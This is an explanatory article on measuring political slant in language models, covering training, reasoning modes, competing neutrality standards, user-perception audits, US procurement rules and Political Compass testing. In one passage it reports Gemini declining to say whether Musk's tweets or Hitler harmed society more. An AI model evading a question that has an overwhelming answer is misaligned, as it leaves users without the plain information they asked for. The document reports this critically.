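# Political slant in language models and whether extended reasoning changes it

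## What a political slant in a language model is, and what reasoning adds

A political slant in a language model is a systematic lean in its answers towards one side of a contested political question, measured against a stated standard. Language models are the programs that produce text in reply to users' requests in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants. Most published tests place these models left of centre. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Going through the arguments on both sides might move an answer towards the middle, or it might only supply better reasons for the side the model would have taken anyway.

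### How developers build a model, and how it answers

The first stage is pretraining. A developer collects a large body of text, mostly web pages but also books, computer code and academic papers, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then changes the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the openly released Qwen3 models were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects.

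Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If asked whether rent control works, a base model may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. Human annotators then compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices as a score. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used this method.

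Automated feedback can replace the annotators. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. The company then trained a reward model on the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. The collected text, the sample responses and the preferences can each introduce a political slant into the finished model.

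To produce an answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, as it did in pretraining. A sampling rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. The setting that matters most here is the temperature, which Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and a high one evens out the probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

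Suppose a model must answer "support" or "oppose" to a question on rent control, and gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1 it answers "support" in about 60 per cent of runs. At temperature 0.5 the share rises to about 69 per cent. If the program always takes the most likely token, the answer is "support" every time, and a tester would mistake a mild tendency for a fixed position.

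### Chat models, reasoning models and thinking modes

A chat model answers at once. Because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, a one-word answer gets very little. Researchers found that they could increase the computation by adding "Let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to the prompt, which makes the model write intermediate steps first. Each step then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the answer. This method, called prompted reasoning or chain-of-thought prompting, requires no change to the model.

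A reasoning model writes such steps because its training rewarded the answers that followed them. To make R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek-AI gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It rewarded correct final answers and output in the required format, but did not score the reasoning itself. During training, the reasoning grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. For R1, the company added ordinary requests, which have no answer key, and used reward models to score the responses. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer, while the harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning.

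A political question such as "Should the city cap rents?" has no answer key to grade against either. Few developers publish this much detail, but if others work in a similar way, the training that teaches a model to reason consists largely of problems quite unlike political ones. The preference stage would then have more influence on the model's political answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then gives a strained reading of every line to justify it. The reasoning system lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and settles on the coffee bean. Comparing candidates can help find the answer to a riddle because a riddle has a solution, but a contested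 question may not have one.

A chat model draws its answer *a* directly from P(*a* | *q*), the probability of that answer given the question *q*. A reasoning model first draws a reasoning text *r*, then an answer that depends on both *q* and *r*. Its probability of giving answer *a* is the sum of P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*) over all the reasoning texts it might write. This formula does not determine which way a lean will move. The answers will mostly agree if nearly all the reasoning texts argue for the same side, but they will vary if the texts reach different conclusions from run to run and each answer follows its own text's conclusion.

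A thinking mode is a setting that turns reasoning on or off, or limits its length, within a single model. *HRBench* (2026) defines it as a parameter that controls how many tokens of reasoning the model may generate before its final answer. The parameter is either an on/off switch or a number between zero and some maximum. In Qwen3, the user sets the switch with a short flag in the message. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also describes a limit on length. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must follow now. The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has produced.

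Models with a thinking mode that can be switched on and off are useful for studying slant because testers can change the reasoning while keeping the rest of the model the same. If they instead compare a chat model with a separately trained reasoning model, the training differs too. However, switching thinking off does not quite turn a model into a chat model. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models with a switch still show reasoning-like behaviour when it is off, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likens the "off" setting to a softened form of thinking.

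Some current models do not let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's guide for developers lists effort levels from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none". According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, users can disable thinking in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but not in Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, which vary the amount of reasoning with the request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that these models may skip reasoning on simple questions at lower effort levels, and that a phrase such as "Answer directly without deliberating" in the prompt also suppresses it. For several leading commercial models, testers can therefore compare lower and higher levels of reasoning but cannot compare either with reasoning turned off. Many open models still let users turn it on or off. Together AI, a hosting company, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.6 Plus among them, all with reasoning on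 by default.

### Slant and prior

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Slant therefore has to be defined relative to a stated standard, such as the midpoint of a questionnaire, the views of voters or the findings of research. The lean also has to be systematic, so one odd reply about landlords is not enough to show a slant.

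An ideological prior is the slant a model shows when neither the user nor the instructions point to a side. If a user asks for the best case for rent control and gets it, the reply reveals little about the prior, because the user chose the side. The same is true of replies written under a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) that tells the model to act as a conservative commentator.

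The term "prior" comes from statistics, where it means the probability someone assigns to a claim before looking at new data. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, use it for expectations that a model absorbs in training. A model's prior is only a tendency in what it writes, whereas a person who believes that rent control hurts tenants can usually give reasons for that view, connects it with other views, and may vote on it.

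If a model gives the word "oppose" a probability of 0.7 when asked about rent control, that does not mean it is 70 per cent sure of any claim about housing. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) helps to show why by separating what each stage of training fits the output probabilities to. Pretraining fits them to the text collection. Fine-tuning on sample responses fits them to a set that developers chose for helpfulness, which may not resemble that collection. Reward-based tuning shifts them towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where they started. None of these stages fits them to the probability that rent control works.

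### One policy, four kinds of slant

Rent control laws limit how much a landlord may charge or how fast the rent may rise. *A dynamical system model of gentrification* (2024) notes that economists have long documented the policy's downsides, but it also cites a study of San Francisco, which found that rent control made tenants more likely to stay in the city, and one of New Jersey, which found that it helped to prevent excessive rent increases. The paper describes the question of whether the benefits outweigh the downsides as far from settled. A language model can show a political slant on such a question in at least four ways.

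A model can lean in the option it picks under forced choice, where it must choose from a list. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) contains two statements that could serve as the options: that limits on rent increases have a positive impact on the amount and quality of affordable housing, and that they have a negative one. These statements concern the policy's effect rather than whether a city should adopt it, and the study labels the "positive" statement a misconception. A model that picks "negative" may be leaning right, or it may be repeating what most economists have found. "Should the city limit rent increases, yes or no?" is closer to a question of political preference.

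When a model answers in its own words, its slant can show in which arguments it includes. A reply that mentions the San Francisco tenants who stayed but not the housing supply, or the reverse, favours one side even if every sentence in it is true. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this asymmetric coverage and lists it as one of five forms of bias, along with presenting a political opinion as the model's own.

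A model can also show a political slant by helping one side more than the other. If one user asks for an essay in favour of rent control and another asks for one against it, each essay can be one-sided, because neither user wants balance. Even-handedness means giving both users work of the same depth and quality. Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position but only bullet points for the other. Refusing to write one of the essays would be a clearer case of unequal help.

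The last kind of slant is factual errors that lean one way. Lee and colleagues described the setting of a published economic study to models and asked which direction of effect the study had found. They focused on cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. A similar test on rent control would cover what particular studies found about rents, construction or length of stay. Every model gets some answers wrong. The errors amount to a slant if they favour one side's expectations more often than the other's, after adjusting for how many of the true findings fall on each side.

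A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, it might look neutral on a questionnaire because it refuses to choose between "yes" and "no", but write consistently better essays for one side.

### Direction, extremity and spread

Testers can describe any kind of slant with three numbers: direction, extremity and spread. For example, each answer might get a score from −2 (strongly left) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly right). Direction is the side the answers lean towards on average, given by the mean score. Extremity is how far the answers lie from neutral on either side, given by the mean of the scores with their minus signs removed. Spread is how much the measured position varies between repetitions or between wordings of the prompt, and can be computed as the standard deviation of the mean score from one run to the next.

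Direction and extremity can move apart, as invented scores for four questions show:

| Condition | Scores | Direction | Extremity |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Little reasoning | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| More reasoning, case A | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| More reasoning, case B | −2, −2, +2, 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In both cases the average moves halfway to the centre. The answers become milder in case A, but in case B they become stronger, and the average moves only because one strong answer now falls on the right. Readers given only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

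Spread can change while the other two stay the same. Five runs with little reasoning might put a model at −0.5, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and −1.5, and five runs with more reasoning might put it at −1 every time. The mean is −1 in both conditions, but the spread falls to zero with more reasoning.

The central question is therefore whether varying the amount of reasoning changes the direction, strength or stability of a model's answers when the model, questions and standard stay the same. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) presents a related hypothesis about measurement, which is that multiple-choice scoring, ordinary chat and chat with reasoning are not interchangeable, and that some may "moderate, amplify, or otherwise change" the position a test records.

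People who say that reasoning moderates a model usually mean that the direction moves towards zero or that extremity falls, and the table shows that one can happen without the other. People who say that reasoning entrenches a slant may mean that answers on the favoured side grow stronger, or that the model gives the same answer however often and in whatever words the tester asks. Reasoning can do both to the same model, because the claims are about different quantities. For example, if the position moves from −1 to −0.5 and the spread falls to zero, the slant has become smaller and more consistent.

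## Choosing the standard against which an answer counts as slanted

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise tariffs (taxes on imported goods), and a model replies: "Probably not. Most research finds that tariffs raise prices for domestic buyers and eliminate more jobs than they save, although they can protect industries a country needs in wartime." One auditor might call this answer left-leaning, while another might call it neutral or even right-leaning, because they are judging it against different standards.

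### Six standards and one answer

Orientation tests award points for each answer and treat the midpoint of the scale as neutral. They are easy to run, and anyone can put the same questions to two models, or to one model with and without reasoning. But the test's author decides what to ask and which answers count as left or right, and the midpoint may not match the average person's views. Many Republicans used to argue for free trade, so an older scoring key might count opposition to tariffs as right-wing, while a newer one might count it as left-wing.

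An auditor can instead use average public opinion from polls as the standard, so that the population, not the test's author, sets the neutral point. But the public can be mistaken about facts, and its average opinion differs from country to country. If people split into two camps, the average may match almost nobody's view. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that researchers often compare models with test midpoints or survey answers without arguing that either is "neutral".

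The main parties' positions are closer to what most people mean by left and right, and party programmes and votes document them. But a point halfway between two parties is not necessarily correct, and voters do not adopt one party's positions as a set. When Stray and colleagues mapped the views of their American participants, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the liberal–conservative divide.

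Unlike polls and party programmes, expert evidence can distinguish a false answer from an unpopular one. It can show what a policy such as rent control or a steel tariff does, but not whether to adopt it. For the tariff, that decision also depends on how someone weighs cheaper goods against the survival of a steel town.

The equal treatment standard doesn't require the auditor to decide where the political centre lies. The auditor only compares the model's arguments for each side, such as its best case for tariffs and its best case against them. The weakness is that two equally empty replies can pass this test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) warns against answers that list facts about both sides without assessing them.

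Giving views equal space can also make a fringe view look stronger than it is. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of encyclopaedia articles, therefore defines neutrality as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion, but someone still has to decide how much weight each view deserves. The audit used model graders, which are language models that score text. When the researchers deleted the definition from the graders' instructions, 86 per cent of the scores in a sample stayed the same. This suggests that the scores mostly reflected a notion of neutrality already present in the models.

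The remaining option is to let users from both parties judge whether an answer is slanted. If the aim is a source that both sides trust, their judgments are the most direct evidence. But surveys cost money, and users may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant.

Here is how the six standards might apply to the tariff answer:

| Standard | Likely verdict on the answer |
| :- | :- |
| Midpoint of a test | Left if the scoring key follows today's parties, right if it treats free trade as a right-wing position |
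| Average public opinion | No slant if most people in the chosen poll oppose higher tariffs, otherwise a slant against tariffs |
| Positions of the main parties | Left, because Republican leaders now favour tariffs more than Democrats do |
| Expert evidence | No slant if the claims about prices and jobs match the research, but no verdict on "probably not" |
| Equal treatment | No verdict until the auditor has also seen how the model argues for each side on request |
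| Users from both parties | Probably left, because supporters of tariffs are likely to object more than opponents |

The same disagreement arises with real answers. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested several chatbots by checking which side's arguments their answers contained. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reported that ChatGPT leaned left 80 per cent of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun with GPT-5.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Without the newspaper's instructions on length and style, 34 per cent of the answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

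The essay's author then kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of each party's supporters favoured the answer assigned to their side. This removed, for example, a question about conquering territory for its resources. The share of answers with only left-wing arguments fell to 15.8 per cent, and 81.1 per cent included arguments from both sides. Model graders looking for any preference between the sides still found at least some leaning to the left in 72.6 per cent of the answers. GPT-5.5 therefore looks fairly balanced when judged by the arguments it includes, but left-leaning when judged by its conclusions.

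A tester can measure how extra reasoning shifts a model's answers without choosing a standard. If the model's mean score moves from −1 to −0.5, it has moved half a point to the right, wherever the tester puts zero. But whether the model has become more moderate still depends on the standard. If average opinion is −1 on the same scale, the extra reasoning has moved the model away from the average.

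### What users from both parties perceive

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the largest early test of users' judgements. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers head to head and produced 180,126 evaluations.

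Users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven companies' models. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, users' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Users perceived the second-strongest left slant in the models of xAI, Elon Musk's company.

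When asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Users rated that answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that there was no consensus. Users found such answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to trust them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

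The best evidence in the study is that Democrats and Republicans both found the models left-leaning. If people saw bias only in what they disagreed with, Democrats should not have seen a left slant. The effect of the neutrality instruction is harder to interpret because the new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and users may have been responding partly to a cautious tone. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo.

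Hall's later essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a new run on models available by late summer 2025. Users rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and xAI's Grok as the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

Stray and colleagues measured approval from both sides of an issue because a refusal to answer might show no slant and still please nobody. For each answer, they computed *s*₁ and *s*₂, the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. They discarded any answer if another won more approval from one side without losing any from the other. From the remaining answers, which form what economists call the Pareto frontier, they chose the one with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂.

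They tested this definition on 20 disputed American policy questions with 7,434 participants. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.60 from the conservative side and 0.72 from the liberal side. Grok 4.1's averaged 0.60 and 0.61, so they look neutral by the gap alone. Answers that gave each side a paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs had a similarly small gap but scored higher with both groups, at 0.68 and 0.69. These balanced answers came out as the most neutral on 60 per cent of the issues.

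On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that the other side was simply wrong. Any auditor who relies on approval has to decide whether such a complaint reveals a fault in the answer.

### When accuracy and balance conflict

Stray and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Many political questions combine the two. According to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans cited it with pride before Donald Trump's presidency. On that view, a model that reports this evidence agrees with the Democrats without being slanted, and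 it would misinform the user if it presented an equally strong case for tariffs to look balanced.

Hall gives a cruder example in *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and the model left the decision to the individual. Hall argues that models should describe the main perspectives when evidence is mixed or values conflict, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

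The usual reply is that experts and sources can lean too. A model trained to defer to academic journals and mainstream journalism will pass on whatever slant they have, including any in their choice of topics. The essay on ChatGPT accepts a similar point about developers, most of whom live in what its author calls an ideological bubble and may not notice a lean that other Americans would. Experts can also move from a finding about prices to a policy recommendation that the finding alone does not support. Hall wants companies to disclose how their models come to treat a question as settled, and warns against an "expert"-driven monoculture.

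Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, whose authors include Hall, tried to reduce the risk by recruiting experts with different professional and intellectual backgrounds. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped to write rules for neutrality, and the team adjusted model graders until they applied the rules much as the experts did. Separate graders checked factual claims. The team then tested four models on 3,135 prompts:

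| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | Direction of the answers that leaned |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each one right |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each one right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each one right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each one left |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate but only third for neutrality, so a single score for "unbiased" answers would have hidden a large difference. The exact figures deserve some caution because the fact-checking grader ran partly on GPT-5.5 and the neutrality grader ran on an earlier Claude model, so either may have favoured its own family. All four models ran at high reasoning effort, so the leans were present with extensive reasoning, but this doesn't establish whether reasoning caused or reduced them.

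The human experts agreed less about facts than about neutrality. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for whether an answer was neutral under the written rules and 0.39 for whether a claim was true. Most disputes over truth concerned how strictly to read a claim, such as whether the evidence justified the words "most states". Expert evidence is therefore a less fixed standard than it sounds, even setting politics aside.

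Grok's results show how hard it is to compare audits that use different standards. Users in 2025 placed it furthest to the left, the two sides approved of it almost equally in the test by Stray and colleagues, and it leaned right under the NewsBench rules. The tests covered different versions of Grok, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference came from changes in the model and how much from the choice of standard.

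### A centre that moves

If slant is measured from the midpoint between two parties, a model can become slanted without changing any of its answers. On an invented scale where −2 means strongly against tariffs and +2 means strongly in favour, suppose Democrats are at −0.5, Republicans at −1 and a model at −0.75, halfway between them. If Republicans then move to +1.5, the midpoint becomes +0.5, and the model, still at −0.75, is now 1.25 points away from it on the Democrats' side.

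According to the essay on ChatGPT, party positions have shifted on several issues, including birthright citizenship, which most conservatives supported until very recently. An auditor could fix the standard at an earlier date, but that also favours a side, because it treats the party that moved as having left the centre even though it may have just as many voters as before. It is safer to state the standard's date and to score models released years apart against the same standard. A comparison of reasoning settings avoids the problem if the tester runs both settings at about the same time.

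### The US requirement for "neutral" models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

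The order thus sets standards for both evidence and neutrality, and the tariff answer could meet the first but not the second. The implementing guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does not rank the two or set a pass mark. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and new contracts must include terms on both principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report offending answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using matched pairs of political prompts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway. It expires in December 2027 unless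 the Office extends it.

Agencies spent much of 2026 turning this into contract language. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had more trouble. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the GSA asked contractors in its March draft to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, then required them in its June draft to ensure it. An industry coalition quoted by Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, objected that contractors who merely supply other companies' models generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

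The final clause is milder. It largely drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October. These can be adapted to each purchase, but compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

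Supporters of the order can point out that a government may specify what it buys, and that users from both parties perceive a lean in most models. The guidance also applies to agencies' purchases and does not regulate what private users can choose. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes the guidance as more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than the order's title suggests. Even Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) that testing models for bias is hard to criticise.

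McSherry objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which different officials could apply to very different things. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also told Will that an administration could still use the clause to press vendors towards its own agenda, although the shorter final version leaves less room for this. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the underlying requirement unworkable technically and contractually. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, instead criticises the guidance as too lax, because it lets vendors evaluate their own models and scrutinises existing contracts only weakly.

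## Giving a model a political orientation test

Researchers who use a test's midpoint as their standard can choose from many questionnaires. One of the most popular is the Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire from the early 2000s that places each respondent on a two-dimensional chart.

### How 62 answers become two coordinates

The test consists of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues count 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, seven on the respondent's country and the world, six on sex and five on religion. For each one, the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

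The website then returns two numbers between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social score from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). "Libertarian" here means favouring personal freedom over authority and does not refer to views on markets. A respondent at (−4, −5) is in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart.

The website does not publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by filling in the test 372 times at random and recording the scores that came back. They fitted a formula to 322 of these attempts and used it to predict the other 50, with a typical error of about 0.003 points. The formula is a plain sum:

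coordinate = constant + *w*₁(*a*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂) + … + *w*₆₂(*a*₆₂)

Here *a*₁ is the answer to the first proposition and *w*₁(*a*₁) is the number of points it adds or subtracts on the axis. Each answer is worth the same number of points regardless of the respondent's other answers.

In this reconstruction, 18 propositions affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. At least four of the economic propositions must therefore come from outside the test's economy topic. The one remaining proposition, about restricting multinationals that create monopolies, affects neither score. The researchers tried all four answers to it on the website, and the coordinates did not change. An earlier reconstruction, for *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), gave counts of 17 and 45.

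Both axes are 20 points long, so each of the few economic items has to count for more. Going from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47. (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20.)

Suppose a model scores −3.5 on the economic axis and −4.0 on the social axis, and the tester then rewords the prompt. If three answers on average economic items change from the left-wing extreme to the right-wing extreme, the economic score rises by 3 × 1.11 = 3.33 points, to about −0.2. The model then looks like an economic centrist, although 59 of its 62 answers are the same as before. Three equally large changes on social items would raise the social score by only 1.41 points, to about −2.6. Smaller changes can also add up. If an item's four options are equally spaced, a single step from "disagree" to "agree" moves the economic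 score by 0.37 points or the social score by 0.16.

Random answers can also produce a score that looks meaningful. Under the reconstructed weights, economic scores from random answers center on zero with a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with about 1.2 for social scores. About one random attempt in six would therefore score −2 or further left on the economic axis.

### The early results

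Researchers began giving the test to ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. The broadest of the early studies, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), gave 11 orientation tests to 24 chat models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama 2 and Qwen. Each model took each test ten times between December 2023 and January 2024.

Rozado sent every question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. A script placed a randomly chosen sentence before the question and another after it to urge the model to pick one of the allowed answers. GPT-3.5 then matched the reply to one of those answers. If none matched, the script resent the question, up to ten times.

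On the Political Compass, the 24 models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Changing three or four economic answers from one extreme to the other would move a score by about as much as the economic average differs from zero. Most of the other tests also placed most models left of centre, but the Nolan Test, which also has two axes, economic and personal, classified most of them as centrists. The same models can therefore look left-wing or centrist depending on the test.

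The scores varied little between attempts. For the typical chat model, the standard deviation across the ten attempts was under 7 per cent of the average score. However, some models often declined to choose an answer. GPT-4 gave no usable answer in 33 per cent of its replies, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Repeating a question until GPT-4 picks an option discards the replies in which it declined, so its score describes how it answers under persistent questioning.

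### Rewording the question and lifting the forced choice

Röttger and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on the prompt. They found 12 earlier papers that gave the Political Compass to language models. Ten of these used a forced choice, and only three checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts.

The researchers first removed the instruction to choose, showing ten models each proposition with its four options and asking for an opinion. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only six were refusals.

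Röttger and colleagues then applied increasing pressure, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still rarely chose an answer. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing once the prompt mentioned dire consequences. Some earlier researchers had defended forced choice as a way to reveal a model's underlying biases. Röttger and colleagues reply that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that choice is poor evidence about the model.

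Next, they kept the forced choice and changed only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Only two models gave enough valid answers for this experiment:

| Model | One wording | Another wording |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Mistral 7B | (−3.6, −5.2) | (−6.0, −3.5) |
| GPT-3.5 | (−1.5, −1.9) | (−3.2, −4.4) |

Each model moved about three points across the chart, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Even so, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

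In the last experiment, the models had to argue a clear position in their own words, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions it had mostly agreed with when picking from a list, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-sided pattern suggests that at least one of the formats pushes a model towards agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the proposition's content. If the freer format had only revealed the models' real views, some answers should have changed in the other direction.

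All ten models date from 2023, and most were small by today's standards. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later models would be more consistent. Their results are therefore a reason to measure each new model's instability, but testers cannot use them to predict how large it will be.

### Three hundred versions of the same test

Debevc and colleagues sample prompts the way pollsters sample respondents. They treat each way of presenting the test as one draw from a large set, and report the average and variation over many draws. They tested eight open models: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four sizes of Qwen 3, with 4 to 32 billion.

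When the model had no political role to play, the researchers varied the presentation of the test in six ways: 14 languages, six choices of introductory note (including none), five wordings of the instruction, two layouts, four styles of answer label and four orderings of the options and labels. They drew 300 of the 13,440 possible combinations for each model by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the settings of each factor evenly without running every combination. Each presentation contains 62 propositions, which makes 18,600 questions per model. The researchers also repeated the test at three levels of numerical precision, since many users run open models in a compressed form.

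The models did not write anything in this experiment. The researchers read off the probabilities that a model gave to the four answer labels, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them to weight the points. Suppose the four answers to an economic item are worth −0.555, −0.185, +0.185 and +0.555 points, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The item then contributes

0.6 × (−0.555) + 0.3 × (−0.185) + 0.1 × 0.185 = −0.37 points.

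A tester who recorded only the most likely answer would enter −0.555 and lose the information that the model was unsure.

Reading probabilities also takes little computation. The whole multilingual experiment took about 40 hours of GPU time, while an English-only version in which the models wrote an answer before choosing took about 672 hours. But reading probabilities gives a model no chance to reason first, so the researchers needed the written version to compare Qwen 3 with thinking on and off. The two settings gave different scores.

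#### Why the order of the options matters

A model with a strong position bias might always pick the first option, which in the standard order is "strongly disagree". On the economic axis these answers would cancel out, because agreement points right on nine items and left on the other nine. The 43 social items split 31 to 12, so the model would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis without using the content of any proposition. That is more than the average social score in Rozado's study.

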